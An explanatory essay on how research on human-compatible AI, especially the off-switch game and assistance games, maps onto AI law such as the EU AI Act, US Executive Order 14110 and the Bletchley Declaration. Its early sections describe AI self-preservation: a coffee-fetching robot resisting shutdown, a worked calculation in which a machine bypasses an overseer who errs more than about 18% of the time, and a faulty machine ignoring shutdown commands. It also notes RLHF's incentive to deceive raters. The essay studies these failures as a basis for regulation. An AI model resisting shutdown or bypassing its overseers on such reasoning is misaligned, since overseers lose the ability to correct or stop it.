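# Turning research on human-compatible AI into government regulation

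## The research ideas and the kinds of legal rule they can become

Human-compatible AI is artificial intelligence that serves human preferences while staying uncertain about what those preferences are. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the idea for general readers in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, after he and his colleagues had worked on the mathematics for some years. Governments have begun to regulate AI, and some of their laws address the same concerns, for example by requiring that a person be able to override a system or that a developer look for dangerous behaviour in a model.

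Turning an idea from the research into a law is harder than this overlap suggests. A law has to cover whatever machines companies build, and those machines may not meet the assumptions the researchers used to prove their results.

The central term in the research is alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value. A system can be misaligned because of a programming error, or because it does exactly what its objective specifies when the people who wrote the objective left something out.

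### The trouble with a fixed objective

In most AI research, people write down an objective, such as a cost to minimize or a reward to maximize, and the machine finds the actions that best achieve it. Russell calls this the standard model. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, he argues that it fails outside the laboratory because people can seldom state what they want completely and correctly.

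His example is the software that chooses what people see on social media. Companies typically set it to maximise clicks or something close to clicks. Showing people what they like increases clicks, but so does gradually changing people so that their clicks become easier to predict, and an objective that counts only clicks does not favour the first method over the second. Russell holds that such systems do learn to manipulate their users, and that this may contribute to political polarisation. He gives no measurements, so the example supports the logic of his argument better than any estimate of the harm.

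A more capable machine makes the problem worse, because it will find more ways to reach the stated goal, including ways to keep people from interfering. Russell's *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even though nobody has given it a survival instinct, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Russell credits the general argument to a 2008 work by Stephen Omohundro. The argument leads to the off-switch problem, which is the question of when a goal-directed machine has a reason to let people switch it off.

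### Russell's three principles and the assistance game

Russell's answer is to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *Human Compatible* proposes three principles in their place:

1. The machine has a single objective, which is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of evidence about them.

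In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) uses "behaviour" broadly to include commands, requests, permissions and the things people choose to leave alone.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) had already given the idea a mathematical form, which later work calls an assistance game. In this game, a human and a robot act in the same environment. The human's preferences are described by a number or set of numbers, θ. The human knows θ, but the robot starts with only a probability distribution over its possible values. At each step, both players act and receive the same reward, R(s, a<sub>H</sub>, a<sub>R</sub>; θ), which depends on the state of the world s, the human's action a<sub>H</sub>, the robot's action a<sub>R</sub> and θ.

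This arrangement gives the human a reason to teach and the robot a reason to learn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate it with a game about office supplies, in which a paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ. The human first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

A human with θ = 0.52 very slightly prefers paperclips. If she thinks only of her own turn, she makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. A robot that starts by treating all values of θ as equally likely, and assumes she is acting only for herself, will infer a clear preference and make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.04 on her own turn, but a robot that infers she is nearly indifferent will make 50 of each, worth 50. Her best choice therefore depends on whether a machine is learning from her.

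### The off-switch game in numbers

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applied the same reasoning to shutdown. A machine with a plan can carry it out at once, bypassing the human, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch the machine off. The machine aims to maximise the outcome's value to the human but is unsure what that value is.

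Suppose the machine estimates that its plan is worth +10 to its human overseer with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Switching off is worth 0. The overseer knows which case is true.

| The machine's choice | If the plan is worth +10 (probability 0.9) | If the plan is worth −20 (probability 0.1) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
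| Defer to a perfect overseer | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Defer to an overseer who errs with probability e | 10(1 − e) | −20e | 9 − 11e |

Acting at once yields 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Deferring to a perfect overseer yields 9, because she stops the plan exactly when it would do harm. The machine therefore gains 2 by leaving its off-switch alone. It defers because her decision contains information it lacks, not because anyone programmed it to obey.

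Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, for any such numbers, deferring to an overseer who always judges correctly is never worse than the alternatives. It is better whenever the machine assigns some probability to the plan being good and some to its being bad.

The last row of the table shows what happens when the overseer makes mistakes. Suppose she has probability e of stopping a good plan and the same probability of permitting a bad one. Deferring to her is then worth 9 − 11e, which is less than the 7 from acting at once if e is above 2/11, or about 18%. Above that rate, a machine of this kind does better for the human, by its own estimate, if it bypasses her.

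The 18% depends on the numbers chosen. If a plan does harm L with probability p and good G otherwise, and acting at once is better than switching off, the break-even error rate is pL / (pL + (1 − p)G). A machine that is confident its plan is safe therefore defers only to an overseer who rarely errs. If the probability of harm falls from 10% to 1%, the machine stops deferring once the overseer errs more than about 2% of the time. If the probability stays at 10% but the harm rises from 20 to 80, the machine keeps deferring up to an error rate of about 47%.

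A fixed error rate is a simplification, because the overseer in the original paper errs less when more is at stake. She lets a plan of value U go ahead with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgement. With the values in the table, deferring to this overseer is better than not deferring until she wrongly stops the good plan about 21% of the time and wrongly permits the bad one about 6% of the time.

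For a machine whose estimate of U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the gain from deferring as

σ² E[π′(U)] − |μ| Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the human permits a plan of value U, π′ is the slope of that function, and C is the event that she overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions follow the true value. The second is what the machine would lose if she intervened at random.

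Making machines very uncertain would make them less useful. In the same paper's simulations, a machine produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but lowered that value, and the loss was steeper when the machine had more options. Deference is also undesirable in some cases. The paper gives the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off-switch.

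### When the machine's model of people is wrong

The calculation assumes the machine's estimates are sound. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that people want an off-switch precisely for when those estimates are wrong. CIRL stands for cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the earlier name for assistance games.

The objection applies to the worked example if a programmer makes a sign error, so that the machine scores the bad outcome as +20 when the human would lose 20. The machine then values acting at once at 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 20 = 11 and rates the plan as good in every case, so any decision to switch it off looks like a mistake. If the machine allows for even a small chance of such mistakes, deferring scores below 11 and the machine goes ahead. It is still uncertain which outcome will occur, but this no longer gives it a reason to wait.

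Carey's own game has a similar structure. A machine can take a safe option worth 1 or a gamble worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human prefers. The machine has a 10% chance of having a sign error, and with the error, it always gambles, whatever the human recommends. The human loses 50 in 5% of plays, an average loss of 2.5 per play, which is more than the most she could gain. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty machine ignores it.

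Carey then hard-codes obedience to the command. The human can now order the safe option first and order shutdown if the machine disobeys, and she earns 0.9 on average. The improvement disappears if the machine can find a way around the point where the command takes effect. Carey concludes that the theorems are "no substitute for a working shutdown button", and that a shutdown mechanism should rest on a small, simple module that engineers can verify and that works even when the rest of the system contains serious errors.

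*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) adds two more ways deference can fail. A machine may not value learning, and one that does may still not be certain to learn people's actual preferences. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues themselves noted that the human's decision is the only source of information in their model. A machine with other sources might disable the switch, consult them, and then decide.

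The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, has raised a related objection, called "fully updated deference". It argues that once a machine has learned all it can about human preferences, it gains nothing more by waiting for human decisions. This is consistent with the formula above, where the first term goes to zero as σ² does. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) discusses the objection for general readers.

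Russell gives a partial reply on full updating in *Provably Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, where he writes that the machine may never become completely certain. Any remaining uncertainty is enough to preserve some incentive if the overseer is perfect, but a little may not be enough if the overseer makes mistakes, as the drop from 18% to 2% shows.

Russell acknowledges in *If We Succeed* that the proof that such a robot never leaves people worse off depends on assumptions about the machine's starting probabilities. He also says that machines must take account of how people make mistakes, because a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warned designers that an overconfident machine will be hard to correct, and left the problem of wrong models to future work.

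These replies describe what a well-built machine would need, but they do not show that a badly built one would defer, so Carey's objection stands on that narrower point. This matters a good deal to anyone drafting a shutdown rule, because the rule is meant for badly built machines.

### Today's leading models are not assistance games

A more basic difficulty is that the off-switch result applies to a machine that is already trying to serve human preferences. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), a paper on designing goals that accept correction, describes making such a machine as a difficult open problem. Companies do not build their leading models as assistance games, so lawmakers cannot assume that those models have the incentive the result describes.

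Developers first train a model to predict large amounts of text, then train it on examples of good answers. They then adjust it with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and training strengthens the behavior that earns high scores. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from people's ratings. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), which Russell co-wrote, describes this sequence and its variants as the dominant way to train general assistants. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a dominant framework for the last stage.

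RLHF rewards a model for answers that raters like, while an assistance game bases the reward on the user's real goal. Laidlaw and colleagues note that RLHF gives the model an incentive to deceive raters, since they can be fooled, and does not encourage it to stay uncertain about what its user wants. In an assistance game, deceiving the user does not increase the reward.

Assistance games have been hard to scale up because the machine must plan under uncertainty about the goal and needs an accurate model of how people behave. Most earlier work used small grid worlds with around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues used a version of the building game Minecraft with more than 10<sup>400</sup> possible goals, in which an assistant helps someone build a house without having seen the plan. A standard reinforcement learning method learned to build almost nothing. Their method, which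 separates predicting the goal from acting on it, cut a simulated human's building actions from about 200 to 158, while the share of the house completed rose from 71% to 80%. It also reduced the work of real players. This is good evidence that the approach can work beyond toy problems. But a Minecraft assistant is very different from a commercial language model, and the paper only proposes using assistance games to train such models.

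A model can still learn to accept correction in another way. *The Veto Variable* (2026), crediting the researcher Paul Christiano, describes how training can reward deference and penalise attempts to avoid shutdown until accepting correction becomes a stable habit. The theorem does not settle whether this has happened in a given model, so that has to be tested.

### Five forms of rule

Russell argues that researchers need to agree on design templates for beneficial AI before policymakers can know what regulations would make sense. Legislators have already begun regulating without these templates, and some forms of rule need them less than others. Five forms are common in safety law, and they differ mainly in what an inspector has to examine to find a breach.

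A design duty requires the product itself to have a certain property. European machinery law requires an emergency stop on most machines, and the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to build them so that people can oversee them. Inspectors check compliance by examining the product, which works where there is a test for the property. They can check whether a stop command halts a system, but there is no established test for whether the system treats the command as evidence about human preferences, so a duty requiring that would be very hard to enforce.

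A process duty requires a company to take certain steps, such as assessing risks and recording the results, and an inspector reads the records. Legislators tend to use this kind of rule when nobody can yet specify a safe product. A process duty based on the off-switch game might require a developer to measure how often its overseers err before relying on them. But unless the rule also specifies what the developer must do after a bad result, it can complete every step and release the system anyway.

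A disclosure duty requires the company to give information to a regulator, customers or the public. The company might have to publish the overseers' error rate, or report an incident within a set number of days. The duty doesn't require the company to change the product, so it has an effect only if someone can understand the information and act on it.

Approval before release requires a company to give an authority evidence and get its agreement before selling a product. Most countries treat new medicines this way. The authority needs a criterion for approval, and the research is less helpful for setting one than it may appear. An official could not use the 18% from the worked example as the highest acceptable error rate, because that figure comes from invented payoffs and changes with them.

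An emergency power allows an authority to order a company to stop, restrict or withdraw something already in use. Aviation regulators used such powers in March 2019, when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX after two crashes. Someone has to notice the danger in time, so the power usually needs to be paired with a reporting duty. The company must also still control the product. An order to a developer does not affect copies of a model that other people have already downloaded.

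### Statute, recital, code and standard

The same words can bind a company or merely advise it, depending on the instrument that contains them.

A statute binds everyone within its scope, and courts or regulators can penalise a breach. The AI Act has this force because it is an EU regulation, which applies in every member state without needing a national law to put it into effect. Legislatures often leave the detail to a ministry or agency. The rules that body writes are also binding if they stay within the power the statute gave it. Examples include statutory instruments in Britain and agency regulations in the United States.

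Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles of an EU law, and they give the reasons for it. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles. They create no duties of their own, and the EU's Court of Justice held in *Nilsson* (1998) that a preamble cannot justify departing from the law's actual provisions. A research idea that appears only in a recital can affect how judges interpret the law, but it does not require developers to do anything.

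The legal force of a code of practice depends on the statute behind it. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models is voluntary, but the AI Act's duties bind providers whether or not they follow it. Those that follow the code can use it to show compliance with the Act, and others must show the European Commission that they comply by other adequate means. British workplace safety law gives its approved codes more weight. Under the Health and Safety at Work Act 1974, if prosecutors prove that a defendant departed from a relevant part of an approved code, the court must treat the breach of the law as proved unless the defendant shows that it complied in another way.

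Technical standards contain the most detail, such as test methods and measurements. Standards bodies write them, largely through committees of industry experts, and companies are normally free to ignore them. In the EU, the Commission can request a harmonised standard from the European standards bodies and, if satisfied, cite it in the Official Journal. A company that follows the cited standard is then presumed to meet the legal requirements that the standard covers. An authority can rebut this presumption with evidence, and the company must find other ways to meet any requirements the standard leaves out. Other standards, including those of the International Organization for Standardization, have no legal force until a statute, regulation or contract adopts them.

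## How to tell whether a law carries a research idea

A statute, recital, code or standard may use a phrase from the research, but similar wording does not prove that it also adopts the idea. Governments worried about controlling machines before anyone had formulated assistance games, and "alignment" is an ordinary word in policy documents. When the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) changed its definition of an AI system in 2023, it said it hoped for "broad alignment" with rules being written elsewhere, meaning only that the definitions should match.

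Three checks help to separate real uptake from coincidence:

1. Shared wording. The legal text uses a phrase specific to the research, or describes the same problem closely enough that a researcher would recognise it.
2. A documented path. A first-hand record, such as testimony, a submission or a list of drafters, connects researchers with the people who wrote the text.
3. An operative duty. A company has to do something because of the text, and an authority can act if it does not.

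One way to check the duty is to imagine deleting the phrase and ask what a company could then stop doing. If the answer is nothing, the phrase creates no duty. Checking the path requires care because drafters consult many people whose advice they don't take. The three checks measure only whether a law adopted the research idea, so a law can fail all of them and still protect people well.

### "Human-centric" is not "human-compatible"

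Many government documents call for "human-centric" or "human-centred" AI. This sounds like Russell's human-compatible AI but has a different origin.

In April 2019 the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, published its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*. It derived four principles from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The OECD adopted its own principles the following month. In *Human Experience and AI Regulation*, Bryson (2024) quotes the OECD principle that AI should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and traces it to British principles from 2011 that she helped write. She adds that people who speak of centring humans now usually mean humans as opposed to corporations or governments, and hardly ever as opposed to machines.

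Lending software that turns people down because of their ethnicity would violate the 2019 principles even if the bank using it could switch it off at any time. A very capable assistant could treat everyone fairly, protect their data and explain its answers, and so satisfy most of the provisions in the 2019 texts. It would still have the problem that worries Russell if it pursued a fixed objective that it could not achieve while switched off.

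The expert group had heard of that problem, since one member, Jaan Tallinn, had co-founded two organisations concerned with catastrophic risks from technology. But the guidelines mention superintelligence only in a footnote, as something that some people consider a long-term concern and many others think unrealistic. The group did ask developers whether they had a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation. This is where the two traditions come closest, although the group asked in order to protect human autonomy, not because it expected a machine to resist.

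The 2019 texts therefore fail the test of wording, and neither created a binding duty. Tallinn's membership shows that a research idea can have a route into a text without appearing in it.

### Russell's own account of his part

Russell's testimony at a US Senate hearing on 25 July 2023 is a better source than the secondary accounts that often credit him with shaping European AI law, usually without evidence. The official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (U.S. Senate, 2023), includes prepared statements from him and from Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning at the University of Montreal.

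In *Written Testimony of Stuart Russell* (2023), Russell stated that he had given "extensive analysis to the early drafting team" of the AI Act, advised members of the European Parliament and spoken in committees. He also co-chaired an OECD expert group on the future of AI and worked with OECD and EU officials on how to define AI. This is good evidence that he had access. But this is his own account of his role, and he did not describe what his analysis recommended or what the drafters did with it.

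Russell's proposals to Congress are more informative. In a footnote, he wrote that assistance games are "far from sufficiently well developed to provide a required template" for deployed systems. He proposed instead that developers demonstrate safety before release, that authorities remove from the market any system that copies itself or breaks into other computers, and that providers build in a proven way to terminate a system and its copies. He took the termination rule from 2018 guidelines by the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a non-profit group.

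A legislature that followed this advice exactly would have passed rules about control that did not include assistance games. Russell did not think his solution was ready to become law, so anyone looking for his influence should look for his account of the problem.

### The definition of an AI system

Russell's account of the problem probably reached one binding text. The Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, defined AI as software that produces outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". This definition assumes that a person has set the objective. But he told the Senate that language models may be forming objectives that nobody has a way to discover.

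*General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) sets out the successive drafts of the definition of an AI system. By June 2023 the European Parliament had replaced "human-defined" with "explicit or implicit objectives". The OECD made the same change that November. In its explanation, the OECD gave ChatGPT as an example of a system that acquires its objectives in training, without explicit programming. The Living Library, a website that collects writing on governance, republished this explanation as an article by Russell. The final Act keeps "explicit or implicit objectives" in Article 3(1).

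The direction of influence is unclear. IAPP's *OECD updates its definition of artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that the OECD's wording would inform the Act's. That may be true of the final text, but the Parliament had adopted these particular words five months before the OECD did. Russell was advising both institutions at the time, so he may have been a common source. The dates are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it.

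A definition decides what a law covers. Under the 2021 wording, a company might have argued that a system with learned objectives fell outside the Act, and the change rules out that argument. The definition shares the research's wording, and its path from the research into the Act is reasonably well documented. But it imposes no duties itself, so it does not require anyone to find out what a system's objectives are.

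### US order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It introduced a category called the dual-use foundation model, meaning a large, general model that performs well, or that someone could easily modify to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security. The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping people to make weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks, and "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation".

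*Frontier AI Regulation*, a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, had listed almost the same danger in almost the same words. They were mainly AI policy researchers, and some worked at AI companies. In December 2023, Politico reported that the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, had played a key role in drafting the order. This is a press account, not a drafting record, but together with the near-identical wording it makes it likely that the idea came into the order from researchers.

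Companies developing these models had to tell the government about their training runs, security measures and safety test results, including the results of any tests of whether a model could replicate itself. They did not have to fix any problems they found. Until officials wrote more detailed criteria, the reporting duty applied mainly to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

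President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. For the little under fifteen months it was in force, it came closer than any other text considered here to passing all three checks by itself. A result on the third check therefore needs a date. An executive order is the easiest kind of rule to undo, because the next president can cancel it without Congress.

### From Bletchley to Recital 110

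Two days after Biden signed the order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England for the first AI Safety Summit. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). *Recital 110* of the AI Act (European Commission) repeats one of the declaration's central phrases.

| | Bletchley Declaration | Recital 110 |
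|---|---|---|
| Phrase | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | The same fourteen words |
| Whose view it is | That of the governments present | That of unnamed "international approaches" |
| What should follow | Governments "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans | A "need to pay attention" to the risks |
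| Legal effect | None | Helps courts to interpret the Act's articles |

The recital does not mention Bletchley, but both texts use the same fourteen words in the same order, which is unlikely to be a coincidence. The EU had joined the declaration, and its negotiators reached political agreement on the Act five weeks later.

Most of the other dangers in the recital closely follow the code of conduct that the G7 governments issued for AI developers on 30 October 2023, including the quotation marks around "self-replicating" and the chain reaction that might affect an entire city. The G7 had taken much of its list from voluntary commitments that American AI companies made at the White House that July. Russell pointed out to the Senate that the companies had promised only to "give significant attention" to such dangers. The recital's wording on these dangers therefore reached European law through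 companies and diplomats, and researchers influenced it only indirectly.

The borrowed phrase is also narrower than the research. A machine aligned with human *intent* does what someone means it to do. If the owner of a social media platform wants clicks, software that wins them by making users more predictable is arguably aligned with the owner's intent. Russell's principles refer to human preferences, which include those of the users. A researcher quoted in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, warned that "key aspects of AI alignment remain under-defined". Neither the declaration nor the Act defines alignment.

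### The article that gives the recital effect

A recital cannot create a duty, so a provider cannot breach Recital 110. The duties are in Article 55, which applies to providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models. They must evaluate their models, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. If a provider fails to do so, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

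Neither Article 55 nor Article 3(65) mentions alignment or control. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk by a model's high-impact capabilities and its effects on matters such as public health, safety and fundamental rights, so a provider might argue that a model's tendency to evade correction is not a systemic risk. A court could rely on Recital 110, which mentions both alignment and control, to reject that argument. Without that wording, Article 55 would still bind providers, but they would have more room to ignore misalignment when they assess their models.

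The recital cannot extend the article beyond its terms. A provider whose misaligned model is outside the systemic-risk category has no duty under Article 55, however closely the model's behaviour matches the recital. If a provider does have that duty but assesses the risk badly, the Commission can establish a breach only by showing that the assessment was inadequate, which is hard without an agreed method for measuring alignment.

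### How general-purpose models came into the Act

Article 55 would have had no place in the Commission's 2021 draft, which sorted systems by their intended purpose. Software for screening job applicants was high-risk because of its use. A language model that could screen applicants, write advertisements and answer medical questions had no single purpose, so its developer escaped most of the duties. Researchers on catastrophic risk objected early and left first-hand records. In August 2021, Cambridge researchers sent the Commission *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues, 2021). The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from advanced AI, lists a position paper from the same month.

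The Future of Life Institute's arguments at this stage were mostly not about alignment. Its *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022) proposed that developers of general-purpose systems should assess foreseeable misuse, keep looking for new risks and have outsiders assess their systems before release. The paper argued that one flaw in a widely used model would spread to hundreds of products, and that small European firms could not check a model that an American company had built. Its examples included a model's bias against Muslims and the leaking of personal data.

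Other campaigners wanted the law to cover developers for their own reasons. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that in October 2022 ten civil society organisations, including the digital rights groups EDRi and Access Now, called for duties on developers. The following spring, researchers including Timnit Gebru and Amba Kak, who are better known for work on discrimination and corporate power, published a brief calling for the same thing. According to the Mozilla Foundation, it had 57 further signatories.

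Boine and Rolnick give most of the credit to ChatGPT, whose release in November 2022 made policymakers realise that the Act had a gap. The release explains the timing of the final provisions better than their origin. Slovenia had already drafted an article about general-purpose AI while it held the presidency of the EU Council, the body that represents member states, and the Future of Life Institute was commenting on that draft in May 2022. The draft would have placed few duties on developers, so the campaign was as much about what the article should require as about whether to have one.

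The institute changed its case after ChatGPT's release. Its paper for the final negotiations, *AI Act Trilogue* (Brakel and Uuk, 2023), opened with AI pioneers' warnings about the safety of advanced systems. That autumn, governments including France, Germany, Italy and Spain challenged the Parliament's approach. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) describes general-purpose AI as one of the most controversial subjects in talks that ended on 8 December after a 36-hour session.

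The records show that people worried about losing control of AI were part of a broader coalition that pressed for the category on which Article 55 depends, but not that these people wrote the phrase in Recital 110. The final law left out the institute's proposal for outside assessment of every general-purpose system.

### Researchers as drafters

The path from research to law is shortest in the Code of Practice that accompanies Article 55, because researchers helped lead the drafting. In September 2024 the Commission's AI Office appointed independent experts to chair the groups that would write it. Bengio, who by then worked largely on AI safety, chaired the group on technical measures to reduce risk. Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher at the Medical University of Vienna, chaired the group on assessing risk. Anderljung, whose paper had anticipated the wording of the US order, was a vice-chair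 of the group on how companies govern risk internally. Researchers did not hold every post, since Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired Anderljung's group. Companies and civil society groups commented on successive drafts.

The finished code, published in July 2025, includes loss of control among the risks that signatories must assess, but it is voluntary, so by itself it fails the duty check. Article 55 is binding but does not mention control, which is mentioned in the non-binding Recital 110. Together, the three texts pass every check, and no others considered here do so and remain in force.

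### Where human-centric principles took in control

The OECD's May 2024 revision of its AI principles brings the two traditions closer. According to a summary in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, people should be able to have a system "overridden, repaired, and/or decommissioned safely" if it risks causing undue harm or shows undesired behaviour. *OECD Revises its AI principles in the Era of Generative AI Proliferation* places this wording in the principle on robustness, security and safety, which treats control as an engineering property of the system as well as a right of the person affected by it.

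"Undesired behaviour" is broad enough to include a machine that does exactly what its objective specifies when the objective is wrong. But the text does not address machines that have a reason to defeat the mechanism, which is the core of the off-switch problem. The idea could have reached the text through Russell's work with the OECD, though nothing in his testimony connects him to this sentence. Because the recommendation is not legally binding, a court could not use it to punish a company that builds a system nobody can safely decommission.

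### China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0

The first version of the Chinese authorities' AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024, described a risk that AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself and try to seize control from people. That description closely resembles Omohundro's argument about why a goal-directed machine would resist shutdown. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, makes preventing loss of control one of its governing principles and calls for AI to remain under human control.

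On wording, the framework does better than the OECD's principles and at least as well as Recital 110. The path from research to the framework is harder to judge. The national internet emergency centre led the drafting, with research institutes and companies, under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, but this doesn't show what research the drafters used. China had also joined the Bletchley Declaration, which could have been a source.

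The framework imposes no penalties, so it does not meet the duty test. It may still matter, because it is meant to guide the national standards that Chinese committees write, and a later rule could make those standards binding. Until a rule makes the passages on loss of control binding, a developer can ignore them without breaking the law.

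## Requiring that a person can oversee the system

Unlike China's framework, Article 14 of the EU AI Act is binding. It requires providers, the companies that develop an AI system or sell it under their own name, to build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. The maximum fine for failing to do so is the same as under Article 55. Article 26 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use the system, such as banks or employers.

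The emphasis on oversight seems to come from the human-centric tradition, according to *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024), a study by researchers in psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. Article 14 nevertheless gives people the power to let a machine go ahead or to stop it, which is the power the off-switch game is about.

### Which systems the two articles cover, and from when

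Under the Act, a system is high-risk if it does one of the tasks listed in Annex III, such as screening job applicants, scoring credit or assessing asylum claims. AI in products such as medical devices and lifts is also high-risk if it affects safety and EU law requires an outside body to check the product. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5–15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

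Most of these duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the law's text. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the two main dates, and Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also covers the longer periods for public bodies.

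| Systems | Date by which the duties apply |
|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems listed in Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Systems in products under the safety laws in Annex I, section A | 2 August 2028 |
| Older systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 |
| Older components of the large EU databases listed in Annex X | 31 December 2030 |

A private company's system that is on the market before the relevant date generally escapes the duties unless its design later changes significantly.

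The Omnibus did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26, but it changed some related rules. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where product makers may follow existing safety law instead of particular requirements of the Act, possibly including Article 14. The existing law must protect people at least as well as the requirements it replaces. The Omnibus also softened Article 4, the general duty to train staff about AI. Companies must now support their staff's learning but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

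Article 14 covers a general-purpose model only as part of a high-risk system, for example when a company builds a language model into recruitment software. The most capable models, which most worry researchers who study loss of control, fall mainly under Article 55, which has no comparable oversight duty.

Some Annex III systems are also exempt from the oversight requirement. Under Article 6(3), a provider can decide for itself that its system poses no significant risk, for example because the system only checks an assessment that a person has already completed. Laux and Ruschemeier object that people may still over-rely on such a system. Article 14 would then offer no protection, because it applies only to systems classified as high-risk.

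### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page shows the text as of 27 July 2026. Under the main duty, in paragraph 1, providers must design high-risk systems, including their screens and controls, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. A court can read "effectively" to mean that the oversight must work, so providing controls is not enough.

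Under paragraph 2, human oversight is meant to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights during normal use and foreseeable misuse. This applies especially to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data and accuracy.

Paragraph 3 requires the measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The provider of a recruitment tool might build a screen that shows why the tool gave an applicant a low score, and tell employers to have a recruiter read every rejected application.

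Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able to do five things:

- (a) understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it well enough to notice faults and unexpected results
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- (c) interpret the output correctly
- (d) decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
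- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

These five requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", so a provider may not have to meet all of them in full for every system. Some are also much easier to check than others. An inspector can press a stop button, but would have to question or test people to find out whether they understand a system's limits. Sterz and colleagues criticise the list for mixing very different levels of detail. They also point out that it mentions the system's output but not its input, which an overseer may need to see to recognise a mistake.

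Paragraph 5 adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If each of them independently missed half of the false matches, a quarter would get past both. The real share would probably be higher, because both people see the same suggested match and may make the same mistake. EU or national law can waive the second check as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone's arrest or deportation.

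### The deployer's duties in Article 26

A provider cannot choose who will oversee the system in use, so Article 26(2) makes the deployer responsible for choosing them. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the necessary support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system operates. If they have reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, they must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend its use. They must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months.

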